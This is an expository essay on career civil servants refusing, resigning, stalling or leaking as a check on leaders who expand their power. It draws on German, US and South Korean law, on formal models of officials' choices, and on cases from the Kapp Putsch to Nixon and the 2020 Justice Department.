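# Civil service noncompliance as a check on executives who expand their power

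## Career officials, unlawful orders and democratic backsliding

Civil service noncompliance is any failure by government staff to carry out an order as given. Officials may refuse outright, resign, stall, or tell outsiders what a superior wants from them. Most episodes are small and concern ordinary disputes inside ministries. The subject has drawn more attention over the past decade because elected leaders in several democracies have tried to escape the legal limits on their power. Leaders need staff to write the memos and move the money, so staff who do not comply act as a check on them, alongside courts, legislatures and elections.

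The officials in question are mostly career civil servants, who are hired on merit and stay in their jobs when the government changes. Political appointees arrive with a particular leader and normally leave with them. The US federal government has roughly 4,000 appointees and more than two million civilian employees, so nearly every order ends up with career officials.

### From patronage to tenure

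For most of the nineteenth century, US presidents filled federal jobs with their supporters. When a new party won, it appointed new postmasters and customs clerks, who owed it their jobs and often part of their pay. In 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot President James Garfield, and in 1883 Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which introduced competitive examinations for about a tenth of federal jobs at first. The act also barred managers from firing staff who refused to do political work or hand over contributions. Later presidents and Congresses extended the system to most of the workforce and added general protection against dismissal. Britain had begun similar reforms with the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854.

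The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 created the present American structure by splitting the Civil Service Commission into an Office of Personnel Management, which runs the system, and a Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears employees' appeals against dismissal. Because the Act generally permits removal only for cause or for unacceptable performance, it has arguably given employees a property interest in their jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), a legal briefing for members of Congress. The government cannot take property without due process, which here means notice and a chance to respond.

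The nineteenth-century civil service reformers mainly wanted competent clerks and honest customs houses. Tenure also lets an official say no to a president, but this is largely a by-product of their aims.

### Executive aggrandizement

*On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, defines backsliding as the state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. It argues that classic coups and blatant election-day fraud have become rarer since the Cold War, while executive aggrandizement, her term and now the usual one, has become more common. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens, one at a time, the courts, legislature, agencies or electoral rules that limit the leader's power. Her cases include Turkey and Ecuador. The leader usually has a real electoral mandate and works through legal channels such as statutes,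 referendums and appointments, and there is no single day on which the democracy ends.

Officials are in a harder position under a government that is expanding its power than they would be in a coup. An army officer who drives a tank to the parliament knows he is joining a coup. An official under an aggrandizing government is asked to reassign an auditor or rewrite an eligibility rule, and most such requests look like routine work. If a friendly legislature has changed the statute first, the order may even be lawful, and then a right to refuse unlawful orders does not protect an official who refuses.

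### The path of an order

In an invented but realistic case, a president wants the benefit records of several hundred people who have organised protests against him. He cannot open the database himself, so he tells the appointed head of the benefits agency to get them, and the head passes the request to the staff.

If the agency follows its own rules, the request goes first to its lawyers, who must advise whether privacy law allows the release. If a lawyer signs a written opinion that it does not, the agency head can overrule the advice or find a more obliging lawyer, but can no longer claim to be unaware of the legal problem. Pulling and matching the records also takes programmers' hours and perhaps a contract, so somebody has to confirm that funds are legally available for the purpose. In the US government, the official who certifies a payment is personally liable if the payment proves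 illegal, so a fairly junior person has a strong reason to ask questions.

Someone must then turn "Get me the files" into a written instruction with names, data fields, a legal authority and a date. The drafter can narrow the request or decline to supply the legal authority. The instruction next goes to field staff, in this case a database administrator who must open an account or run a query. In the last step, the files leave the agency.

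Someone can stop the order at any of these handovers, but the effect differs. An objection at the legal stage stops it before anyone has done harm and leaves a record, but a leader in a hurry can skip the lawyers. The order still needs the administrator at the keyboard, who knows the least about why it was given and may have the most to fear from refusing it. *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* (Gotbaum and O'Keefe, 2026) describes a case from 2025. A court had prohibited DOGE, the cost-cutting team under Elon Musk, from accessing Social Security records, but many Social Security Administration employees kept giving it access because they feared dismissal. The judge had settled the legal question for the time being, but employees still had to apply the ruling.

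### Forms of noncompliance

Officials who decide not to comply can be more or less open about it. The most visible way is to refuse outright, usually giving a reason, and stay in the job to face the consequences. Resignation is nearly as open, although officials who leave can keep their reasons private, and the order passes to their successors. Gotbaum and O'Keefe report that Tracee Mergen, a supervisor in the FBI's Minneapolis office, resigned in January 2026 after an instruction to stop investigating the immigration agent who had killed Renée Good.

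Disclosures to outsiders vary in how open they are. A signed complaint to an inspector general or a legislative committee is almost as open as a refusal, while an anonymous leak to a newspaper reveals the order but not the official who leaked it. The least open form of noncompliance is slow-walking, which means delaying an order while appearing to carry it out. The official asks for another legal opinion or schedules a meeting for next month, and the superior may never learn whether the delay was obstruction or ordinary office slowness.

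Objection alone does not count as noncompliance. An official who tells a superior that an order looks illegal but then carries it out has complied.

### Unlawful orders and disliked ones

An unlawful order is one that would require an official to violate a statute, the constitution or a court order. If a new government tells the environment ministry to start repealing a pollution rule by the proper procedure, the order is lawful even if the ministry's scientists oppose it. If the government instead tells the ministry to keep the rule but stop enforcing it against a donor's factory, the order is probably unlawful. Gotbaum and O'Keefe stress that US law does not let public servants disobey an order solely because they disagree with the policy. An employee's own view that an order is illegal also does not settle whether it is. Whether officials may ever go further than the law allows is a dispute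 about legitimacy that no statute resolves.

Lawful and unlawful orders are easy to tell apart in theory, but often not when an official receives one, because the statutes that give a leader power tend to use terms that are open to interpretation. For example, US presidents may make "necessary" exceptions to the competitive civil service, and the Congressional Research Service describes litigation over whether judges can review what counts as necessary at all. A personnel officer who has only a few hours to decide is unlikely to judge this better than the courts.

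Officials sometimes lack the facts they need to judge whether an order is lawful. A freeze on payments to one region may be part of a routine audit or a punishment for how the region voted, and the clerk who enters the freeze cannot tell which. The leader's lawyers may well have signed an opinion that the order is legal. An unlawful plan can also be divided into harmless-looking tasks, with one person exporting a list of names, another matching the addresses and a third printing the letters. Courts do eventually rule, but sometimes years after an official has had to decide whether to comply.

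One response is to reserve refusal for glaring cases. In *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, a commentary on South Korea's martial law crisis, Yoomin Won accepts that low-ranking officials find it difficult to question orders and that it is "not even desirable" for them to do so in general. Won makes an exception for orders that clearly do not make sense. This standard suits a sudden and flagrant seizure of power, but it is much less useful when an executive expands power in small steps, because each order usually makes sense on its own.

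### What the law tells an official to do

Any legal rule on refusing orders has to settle who bears the risk when an official and a superior disagree about whether an order is lawful. Germany, the United States and South Korea have settled this differently.

German law starts from a duty to object. Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act makes federal officials fully and personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do on duty. It then lays down a procedure that German lawyers call remonstration:

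1. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must raise the doubt with the immediate superior without delay.
2. If that superior upholds the order and the doubt remains, the official must take it to the next superior up.
3. If the higher superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out and no longer bears personal responsibility for it. The official can demand the confirmation in writing.
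4. Neither the duty to carry out the order nor the release from responsibility applies if the conduct would violate human dignity. The same holds if the conduct would be a crime or a regulatory offence and the official can recognise it as one.

When an emergency leaves no time to reach the higher superior, the official must carry out the order if the immediate superior insists, with the same exceptions.

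This procedure makes silence a breach of duty, and it makes a senior official take responsibility for a doubtful order, possibly in writing. That may be enough of a deterrent where senior officials expect someone to examine the file later. But many unlawful orders are not offences. An agency might be told to refuse a permit on a pretext, or to spend money on something the budget does not cover. Once the higher superior has confirmed such an order, the German official must obey it. If the order came from the minister, the superiors who confirm it may themselves answer to the minister.

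American federal law has no such ladder. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), managers may not punish an employee for refusing to obey an order that would require the employee to violate a law, rule or regulation. In 2016 a federal appeals court held in *Rainey v. MSPB* that "law" in the older text meant only statutes, so a State Department employee who had refused an order because it would breach a procurement regulation had no protection. Congress then added "rule or regulation" through the Follow the Rules Act, which passed unanimously and which President Trump signed in 2017. Gotbaum and O'Keefe argue that federal employees may, and "arguably must," refuse an illegal order, but the clause only forbids punishing them for refusing.

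The protection also applies only after the employee has refused and the agency has retaliated. The employee can then complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates, or go to the MSPB, which decides whether the order was in fact unlawful. The clause covers refusal of an order that would require a violation of the law, whereas the neighbouring clause on whistleblowers covers anyone who reasonably believes they are exposing one. On the plain wording, an official who refuses in good faith but is wrong about the law is not protected.

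The two bodies that referee these disputes are also vulnerable to the president. Gotbaum and O'Keefe write that the administration has systematically undermined both, and that the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, has let the president fire most heads of independent agencies at will. They also write that most federal employees have never heard of the Follow the Rules Act, which is plausible, though they cite no survey. Section 2302 also excludes posts of a policy-making character, which is one reason moving a career job into that category matters.

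Article 57 of South Korea's National Public Service Act requires civil servants to obey their superiors' official orders. The original 1949 text also gave them a right to express an opinion, but the military removed it in a 1963 revision, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Obedience to Conviction*. The Supreme Court softened the duty to obey in 1988, when it held, in the case of police officers who had tortured a student to death, that subordinates have no duty to follow a plainly illegal order. *공무원의 의무위반에 대한 고찰*, Patent Court judge 이's study of officials' breaches of duty, likewise lists a lawful order among the conditions of the duty to obey. The business newspaper Financial News paraphrases Article 57 as a duty to obey "lawful orders". Korean officials therefore already had a legal argument for refusing a flagrantly illegal order, but they had neither an explicit right to refuse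 under the Act nor an accompanying ban on reprisals.

After Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, the government of his successor, Lee Jae Myung, drafted changes to the rules on obeying superiors. *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse* (Hwang, 2025) describes the draft, which would have officials work "under the guidance and supervision" of superiors rather than "obey" them. Officials could object to an instruction, and could refuse it if they had reasonable grounds to believe it unlawful. Agencies could not discipline them or deny them promotion for doing so. A matching amendment would cover local government staff. The phrase "reasonable grounds" would protect officials who reasonably but mistakenly believed an instruction was unlawful, which the wording of the American clause does not do.

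The change was still a plan, though some headlines at the time treated it as done. The ministries took public comments until 22 December 2025 and meant to send the bill to the National Assembly before the end of the year, with effect about six months after passage, Asia Business Daily reported. They left the procedure for judging whether an order is illegal to a later decree. It is uncertain whether the Assembly has since passed the bill. The idea spread to other drafts. In February 2026 the government's task force on prosecution reform revised its bill for a new prosecution office to ban reprisals against those who object to a superior (검찰개혁추진단, *중대범죄수사청법안 및 공소청법안 재입법예고 실시*, 2026).

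The government backed a stricter test for soldiers, who could refuse only a "clearly" unlawful order. The lawmaker Yoo Yongwon objected even to this, arguing that legitimacy is too vague a standard for an organisation in which a second's delay can cost lives (Asia Business Daily, *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders Could Undermine*). By June 2026 the defence ministry was considering something closer to the German sequence. Soldiers would first object, so that someone could assess the order's legality, and could refuse only in certain cases (Asia News Network, *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*, 2026). That month, Article 25 of the soldiers' service act still required soldiers on duty to obey their superiors' official orders, as quoted in *軍명령 거부절차 마련 검토…우선 이의제기→위법시 거부 가능* (김, 2026).

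## Why an executive's dependence on officials can stop an order

Legal protections for officials who refuse matter only because leaders cannot do the work themselves. Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, here a president or prime minister, needs an agent, here an official, to carry out a task. The agent may want something else and usually knows more about the job. The principal sees only part of what the agent does and has to reward or punish on that basis.

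If a president asks for protesters' benefit records and the files do not arrive, he cannot easily tell whether the database was hard to search or the administrator stalled. He can order an investigation, but he depends on the investigators too. *The Problem of the Mad King*, an essay in the magazine *Persuasion*, describes rulers who used a household corps of eunuchs to control their bureaucrats. The eunuchs began acting independently, and the court had to set up a "eunuch rectification bureau".

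In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates described how officials can use this freedom to work, to put in less effort than the job needs, or to try to make the policy fail. They argued that because a supervisor with many subordinates can watch each of them only briefly, punishment affects officials' behavior less than their own preferences and their colleagues' example do. Most of the American public employees they studied worked hard, largely because they believed in the job. A leader therefore gets much cooperation without enforcing it, but may lose it by asking for something the staff find repugnant.

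Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers*, calculated how much effort a ruler can buy when he cannot observe it. Their ruler gives a security service a budget B. The service spends an amount S on protecting the regime and pockets the rest. The regime survives with probability αS, where α is the service's competence, and if it falls the service loses a share γ of what it pocketed. The service does best by spending

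S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ)

or nothing, if that figure is negative. Even a service whose whole gain depends on the ruler (γ = 1) keeps half the budget. With α at 1, a budget of 0.5 and γ at 0.8, it spends 0.125, a quarter of what it received. At γ = 0.6 it spends nothing.

This is a model of corruption in autocracies, but γ has a rough counterpart in a ministry. A career official whose salary and pension continue under the next government has little stake in the current leader's survival. Even a large and well-funded service may not act when the leader needs it. In October 1989 the East German security minister told the Stasi, the largest secret police force in the world relative to population, to begin mass arrests. Dragu and Gieczewski write that its local branches ignored him.

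### The official's choice

An official with a doubtful order has costs on both sides. Obeying may trouble the official's conscience, and a later government may prosecute or dismiss those who took part. Refusing may cost the official the job, part of the pension or a promotion. In symbols, the official refuses if

m + qK > dL

Here m is the moral burden of obeying, K is the penalty for having obeyed, and q is the chance that the official ever receives that penalty. L is the loss the leader can inflict on an official who refuses, and d is the chance that the leader does so.

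Suppose an official would pay $10,000 to avoid carrying out the order, and sees a 5 percent chance of being prosecuted later for obeying, at a cost of $200,000. The expected cost of obeying is $20,000. If dismissal would cost $100,000, the official refuses whenever the chance of being dismissed for refusing is below 20 percent. Real officials don't make this calculation, but it helps to show what would change their minds.

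A leader can lower q by promising pardons. A signed legal opinion also lowers q, and probably m, because the official can believe that someone competent has checked the order. The power to dismiss at will raises d. Legislators can push the other way by raising K, as they did for the American officials who certify payments. A good private-sector job offer lowers L, and deliberate delay lowers d because it is hard to detect. The German procedure for objecting to orders moves qK from the junior official to the superior who confirms the order.

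The value of q is hard to judge at the time. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, while courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than 20 years after their dictatorships ended. Officials also have to guess at d. In the model in *Bureaucratic beliefs and law enforcement*, front-line officials use their beliefs about what kind of ruler they have to judge whether he would investigate if he saw a law going unenforced. A leader with a reputation for checking can therefore get compliance without checking very often.

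### An order that passes ten offices

Most orders need more than one official to carry them out. Suppose, for illustration, that an order has to pass through ten offices, and each complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that the order gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ten offices decide independently | 0.9^10 | 0.35 |
| The leader can replace each refuser once | (1 − 0.1^2)^10 | 0.90 |
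| All ten offices share one disposition | 0.9 | 0.90 |

In the first case, nine in ten officials are willing to obey, yet the leader still fails about two times in three. This is mainly because the order must pass through so many offices. With only three, it would get through 73 percent of the time.

Replacing officials who refuse removes nearly all of this protection. An office then blocks the order only if both the first official and the successor refuse, which happens one time in a hundred. This assumes that the successor comes from the same pool and arrives in time. A leader who can choose the successor will be even more likely to get the order carried out, but one who needs it carried out immediately may not have time to replace anyone.

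If officials in all ten offices would respond to an order in the same way, having ten offices gives no more protection than having one. Officials can end up alike because they have the same training or fear the same dismissal, and ten copies of one AI system would be an extreme case. However, when officials who think alike do refuse, they all refuse, and the executive gains nothing by replacing them from the same pool.

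The same arithmetic applies to lawful orders. A government whose lawful orders failed two times in three could not govern. Even if every office complied with 99 percent of lawful orders, one order in ten would fail. Dependence on many officials is a useful check only if they refuse unlawful orders far more often than lawful ones, and they often cannot tell the two apart.

### Refusing together

Refusing an order is safer for an official when more colleagues also refuse. Suppose a leader can dismiss up to ten people from an agency of a hundred without stopping its work. If five people refuse, he can dismiss all of them. If sixty refuse, each has a one-in-six chance of being dismissed. The official in the earlier example, who refuses when the risk is below 20 percent, would join the sixty but not the five, even though his conscience and his pension are the same in both cases. This is a coordination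 problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

Theorists have studied the problem mostly among citizens who protest. *The Punisher's Dilemma* (De Mesquita, Myatt and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that repression also harms the government, which is therefore less willing to punish a large resistance than a small one. Harsher punishment can sometimes increase participation, if carrying it out would also do the government more harm. *Reaction time* (2025) finds that when everyone acts at once, a government can be sure of deterring them only if it has the capacity to punish many people. Deterring people who come forward one at a time can take fewer resources. An order moving through a ministry is more like the second case, since each official receives it alone and the leader may need to frighten only the next person in line.

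*The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models how administrators respond to illegal orders. A ruler chooses a policy on a line, and policies beyond a certain point are illegal. A large number of administrators then decide simultaneously how much effort to put into carrying it out. Those who work on an illegal policy may be punished, but only after the ruler has lost power, which is less likely if their average effort is high. An administrator who expects colleagues to work hard therefore sees little risk of punishment and works hard too, while one who expects them to make little effort sees a greater risk and also holds back.

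In the paper's worked example, administrators put an effort of 2 into a legal policy. An illegal policy has two stable outcomes, with efforts of 1.876 and 0.592. Under the paper's formula, the chance of eventual punishment is about 3 percent when effort is 1.876 and 84 percent when it is 0.592.

The ruler takes this into account, because a legal policy that staff carry out well can be worth more to him than an illegal one that they carry out badly. He obeys the law only when the policy he wants lies within 0.124 of the legal limit if he expects the high effort, but up to a distance of 1.408, more than eleven times as far, if he expects the low effort. The penalties are the same in both cases, and only the administrators' expectations of each other differ. The exact ratio depends on numbers that Dragu and Polborn chose for the example. They conclude that well-publicised laws can restrain a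 ruler partly because each official can learn from them what the others are likely to regard as out of bounds.

A variation on the example comes closer to executive aggrandizement. The legal limit is 1.8 and the ruler would like a policy of 3. Administrators tolerate small breaches, so they work hard on any policy up to 2 and deliberately work slowly on anything beyond that. The ruler's payoff is 0.8 if he obeys the law, 0.592 if he chooses 3, and 0.876 if he chooses 2. He therefore chooses 2, which breaks the law by a small amount. The administrators still constrain him, but at a looser limit than the legal one.

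The model also assumes that the ruler cannot change the legal limit, because that limit represents fundamental human rights. But a leader seeking more power can often have the statute changed before giving the order, which removes the threat of punishment on which the model depends.

Officials also consider events outside their own offices. *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith, 2016) models a regime's opponents and its supporters as two groups that each have a coordination problem, where the outcome in one group affects the other. Scott Tyson's *The Agency Problem Underlying Repression* (2018) belongs to a group of models about coordination and commitment between rulers and their agents. Commitment is difficult because a ruler who may fall next month cannot credibly promise a reward for next year, which leaves staff with the least reason to obey when he most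 needs them.

*The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* argues that constitutional rules reflect an existing balance between rulers and the administrators they need, whereas many accounts of the rule of law rely on citizens resisting abuses together. If the paper is right, the written rules may no longer bind a leader who stops needing administrators.

### Who stays in a protected job

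Job protection also affects what sort of people fill the offices. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models a legislature that employs "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who care only about pay. Officials must work to gain expertise that is worth little elsewhere, and outside employers eventually pay more than the government. The legislature cannot pay a bonus for learning the job, but it can offer officials discretion to choose policy within set bounds. Slackers don't value discretion, so they never learn the job and they leave. Zealots may learn it and stay, but only if they expect to keep the job.

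Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning takes a zealot 3 units of effort and that the later influence is worth 5 units after subtracting the pay given up. Ignoring any earlier benefit, a zealot with a 90 percent chance of keeping the job expects to gain 4.5 units, so learning is worthwhile. With a 50 percent chance, the expected gain is only 2.5, so the zealot does not learn.

The model has two possible outcomes. In one, nobody becomes an expert and everyone soon leaves, much as under patronage. In the other, all the experts who stay have policy views of their own. "Neutral competence", the ideal of an expert who serves any government equally well, occurs only when officials and the legislature already want the same thing.

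The model helps explain why experienced officials may have their own reasons to resist a leader, but it doesn't include illegal orders. A zealot in an environment ministry cares about pollution and may be indifferent to the constitution. The same motive could lead that person to stall a lawful repeal of environmental rules. Relatedly, Ujhelyi (2014) finds that civil service reform often forces a choice between a better bureaucracy and better performance from politicians.

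### Loyalty against competence

A leader whose officials refuse orders can appoint people who will not refuse, but they may be less competent. "Dictators and Their Viziers", by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, is what the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a dictator needs a minister, whom plotters may try to recruit. A competent minister is better at judging whether a plot would succeed, and so is more dangerous when the dictator is weak. A mediocre minister is safer because he cannot tell a strong plot from a hopeless one. Insecure dictators therefore choose mediocre ministers. In a 2013 Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two called it a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise estimates.

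Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, attributes the trade-off between loyalty and competence to subordinates' other job prospects. Subordinates choose how loyal to be, and their loyalty affects whether the dictator survives. Capable subordinates have better prospects under somebody else, so they have less reason to protect the dictator.

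Both models concern a ruler's close associates, and a payments clerk cannot join a coup the way they can. But competence probably matters in a similar way lower down, because an official who knows the procurement rules will notice when an order breaks them. A leader who fills the ten offices with loyalists gets fewer refusals but more mistakes. Suppose each loyalist obeys 99 percent of the time but does the task correctly only 90 percent of the time. The order then succeeds with probability (0.99 × 0.9)^10, or about 0.32, slightly less than with ten capable officials who each refuse one order in ten. How much competence real purges destroy is an empirical question. Some orders, such as stopping an inspection, take hardly any skill, so a leader loses almost nothing by using loyalists to carry them out.

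Loyalty is also hard to observe. In Morelli and Sasso's *Bureaucrats under Populism*, populist leaders prefer loyal officials to competent ones. Some competent officials feign loyalty and carry out the leader's policy to keep their jobs, while others do what they think is right and lose theirs. Officials become more likely to feign loyalty as they expect more populist leaders. A ministry can therefore keep its competent officials and still lose much of its capacity to resist.

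### When resistance provokes a purge

In the models so far, the leader's powers over staff are fixed, but resistance can give leaders and voters a reason to change those powers. Heo and Wirsching (2025), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency*, describe officials who dislike a reform and damage public services so that voters will blame the politician behind it. Officials are most likely to do this when voters are torn between the reform and the status quo. Voters then learn less from seeing a service get worse, because either a bad reform or sabotage by staff could be the cause. The reform need not be unlawful in this model, so the model is mainly a warning about how noncompliance can harm an ordinary democratic government.

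Gratton and Lee, in *Drain the Swamp*, ask why voters might want to replace experienced officials with novices. Experienced officials deliver services more effectively and are better at spotting emergencies, but their effectiveness also gives them more power over policy. Voters who disagree with them may accept a less capable state to get the policies they want. Morelli and Sasso likewise find that populists replace more officials when the bureaucracy is strong. A civil service that is good at blocking a leader may strengthen the case for removing its members.

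In the ten-office example, a leader has a similar reason to want the power to replace officials. If each office has a 99 percent chance of complying, being able to replace every refuser once raises the order's chance of success only from 90 percent to almost 100 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, that power raises it from 35 to 90 percent, so a leader would fight much harder for it. If each has a 50 percent chance, the order still succeeds only about 6 percent of the time after one round of replacements. The leader then has to change the pool of officials by purging staff on a large scale or recruiting for loyalty.

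Fear of defection can also make a leader more repressive. *Repressive agent defections* models a leader who relies on agents who may desert him if they think he is about to fall. Repression affects how likely they think his removal is, so he has a reason to use it to keep them from deserting as well as to subdue his opponents.

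## Open refusal and resignation

When officials openly refuse an order, courts, unions, legislators or crowds are usually working against it too, so it is hard to tell how much of the result the officials caused. It also matters that in several of the best-known cases the officials were appointees, not career officials.

### The Kapp Putsch of 1920

On 13 March 1920 about 5,000 soldiers from a right-wing volunteer brigade occupied the centre of Berlin to stop the German government from disbanding them. Nearly all the generals in the city had refused to fire on the brigade. President Friedrich Ebert and most of his ministers fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, who ran agricultural credit banks in East Prussia, declared himself chancellor. To govern, he needed the ministries to take his orders and the Reichsbank, the central bank, to give him money.

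*Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht 1966) gives a career official's account from inside the Chancellery. Before the rebels arrived, Brecht put the building's metal stamps in his overcoat pocket, because he remembered how bare the 1918 revolutionaries' decrees had looked without them. A man came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether Brecht would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht said he knew only Chancellor Bauer and had sworn an oath to the constitution. The man pointed out that Brecht had also sworn an oath to the Kaiser, yet had gone on to work for Ebert. Brecht replied that the last imperial chancellor had told officials to work for Ebert, but nobody with any authority had told them to work for Kapp. He walked out with the stamps and took a train to join the government.

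Schneider (2021) reports in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* that the Reichsbank refused to pay Kapp's soldiers. It required an authorised signature on his request for ten million marks, but the undersecretaries in the ministries would not sign, and the cashier rejected Kapp's own signature. Sharp and Jenkins add in *The Anti-Coup*, a guide to resisting coups, that qualified people turned down posts in his cabinet.

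Meanwhile the Social Democrats and the unions had called a general strike. It began in Berlin on Sunday 14 March and spread across the country on Monday, when 12 million people stopped work. Trains, trams, post and telephone exchanges shut down. Kapp threatened to have strike leaders and pickets shot, and soldiers fired on strikers in several places. On 17 March the Berlin security police demanded Kapp's resignation, and he gave up.

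Brecht attributes the failure of the Kapp Putsch equally to the shallowness of the venture, the resistance of the workers, and the loyalty of most state secretaries, the top career officials in the ministries. He was one of the loyal officials himself. Other accounts describe many senior officials as sympathetic to Kapp and waiting to see who would win. In the eastern provinces, a considerable number went over to him. Schneider reports that Prussia later removed 88 district administrators and six more senior provincial officials for their readiness to follow the putschists. The civil servants' federation endorsed the strike only on 16 March, although many of its members had joined earlier.

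The officials' refusal probably mattered most over the first weekend, before the strike reached full strength. By Tuesday, even willing officials would have had no trains or telephones. Kapp might have held out longer against the strike with money and a functioning administration, but nobody can say whether he would have won.

The officials in Berlin also had an unusually easy decision, because Kapp had no legal claim to office. Brecht contrasts this with 1932 and 1933, when the constitutional president himself appointed Papen and then Hitler as chancellor. In both situations, he writes, most ministry officials supported the president. The same habit of loyalty that had obstructed Kapp therefore helped Hitler. The new government dismissed Brecht within days. According to Schneider, the republic's enemies had learned from Kapp's failure, and from Hitler's own failed putsch in 1923, to wear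 democracy down from within.

### Nixon and the tax files

Richard Nixon was the lawful president, so officials who refused him had to object to the order itself. He wanted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit his political opponents, and went through three commissioners trying to get it done. The first, Randolph Thrower, clashed with the White House over such requests until Nixon ordered his removal in January 1971. Nixon said he wanted a successor who would "go after our enemies and not go after our friends", according to Tax Notes, a publication for tax specialists.

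The attorney general had promised that Johnnie Walters would cooperate. On 11 September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Walters a list of people to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Koncewicz (2014) reports in *Too Many Nice Guys*, a history based partly on Nixon's tapes, that Dean pressed again later that month. Walters told him that the project would invite disaster and kept the list in his safe. He later remembered days when he could only sit in his office and sob. He left in the spring of 1973.

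Nixon then wanted George Webster, a lawyer whom his aide Charles Colson recommended as a total loyalist. Shultz opposed the choice, and the White House discovered that Webster had committed tax violations. Nixon appointed Donald Alexander instead, who announced that he would apply the tax laws without regard to political affiliation. Alexander said the White House had appointed the wrong man if it wanted anything else.

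Walters, Shultz and Alexander were all appointees. Koncewicz attributes their resistance to their being moderate Republicans who placed the duties of office above loyalty to Nixon, and finds the same attitude among the budget officials who refused his order to cut research money for universities. Career employment at the IRS also mattered, because it limited what a new commissioner could do for the White House. A 1952 reform had abolished all but one of the agency's political posts. Tax Notes describes a memo in which Dean complained that the administration had been unable to place Nixon's supporters in the bureaucracy below the commissioner.

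Feinsilber's *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure* reports that a congressional committee investigated for six months and found no evidence that the IRS had conducted harassing audits of the 575 people on a list from Dean. The committee also noted that Walters had never reported the White House's apparently illegal requests to the Justice Department. He had protected the people on the list but left the White House free to try elsewhere.

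Time's *More Evidence* reports that Nixon's aides often bypassed the IRS commissioners and got tax information from an assistant commissioner, Vernon Acree. According to one aide's secret testimony, Acree explained that an anonymous letter could set off an audit, and he used this method against a newspaper editor. Nixon later promoted him to run the Customs service. If the commissioner held the agency's only political post, Acree was presumably a career official, and he helped the White House more than the commissioners Nixon had appointed.

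Refusing Dean's list protected the people named on it but did not protect the agency as a whole from political use. Koncewicz writes that Shultz himself had earlier given way over an investigation of Lawrence O'Brien, the Democratic Party's chairman. The IRS also had a unit, the Special Service Staff, that kept files on political activists. The Church Committee, the Senate's inquiry into intelligence abuses, counted some 8,000 people and 3,000 organisations on the unit's list. The unit operated under both Thrower and Walters until Alexander shut it down in 1973.

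### The order to fire Archibald Cox

By October 1973 Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, had won two court decisions in his attempt to get Nixon's tapes. On 19 October Nixon instructed the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to tell Cox to stop seeking the tapes through the courts. The next day Cox explained on television why he would not stop, and Nixon ordered Richardson to fire him. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would dismiss Cox only for "extraordinary improprieties", so he refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The third in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, fired Cox the same evening, in what newspapers called the Saturday Night Massacre.

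All three men were appointees, and Richardson and Ruckelshaus, who refused to fire Cox, helped to find someone who would. Koncewicz reconstructs a meeting at which Richardson asked both colleagues what they would do. Bork had made no promise to the Senate and thought the president was entitled to fire Cox. Richardson urged him to do it, because he and Ruckelshaus feared that Nixon would otherwise put a White House figure in charge of the department and provoke many more resignations. Bork planned to resign afterwards, but Richardson persuaded him to stay. When Nixon's chief of staff told Ruckelshaus that a refusal would damage the handling of the war in the Middle East, Ruckelshaus suggested waiting a week to fire Cox, but Bork agreed to do it within hours.

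The order failed politically only after Bork had carried it out. More than 300,000 telegrams reached Congress and the White House, and Nixon's Gallup approval rating fell from 38 percent in August to 27 percent. Twenty-one members of Congress introduced impeachment resolutions, according to *What Was the Saturday Night Massacre*. Nixon accepted a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, who resumed the investigation.

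There would probably have been a public outcry even if Richardson had quietly obeyed the order to dismiss Cox. Cox had just made his own case on national television, and 75 percent of respondents in an NBC poll opposed his dismissal. But the White House had wanted to present Cox as a partisan who had exceeded his powers, and that was much harder once Nixon's own attorney general had resigned over the matter and told reporters that he would have done what Cox did. Richardson's resignation mainly informed the public and Congress, and it had an effect because Congress was able and willing to act.

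### The Justice Department after the 2020 election

In December 2020 President Donald Trump wanted the Justice Department to support his false claim that fraud had cost him the election. Jeffrey Clark, an appointee who was running two of its divisions, drafted a letter to Georgia's leaders. It said the department had significant concerns about the vote and urged them to call the legislature into special session. The acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, were also appointees. They knew the department had found no fraud large enough to have changed the result, and they refused to sign.

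Trump met them at the White House on 3 January 2021 and considered giving Rosen's job to Clark, who was also there. In terms of the ten-office example, he had already found a replacement. Those present later told congressional investigators that Donoghue and Steven Engel, the head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, warned Trump that its senior leaders would resign together if he appointed Clark. Donoghue thought that hundreds of others might follow, including career prosecutors. The White House counsel also opposed the plan. After nearly three hours, Trump left Rosen in place.

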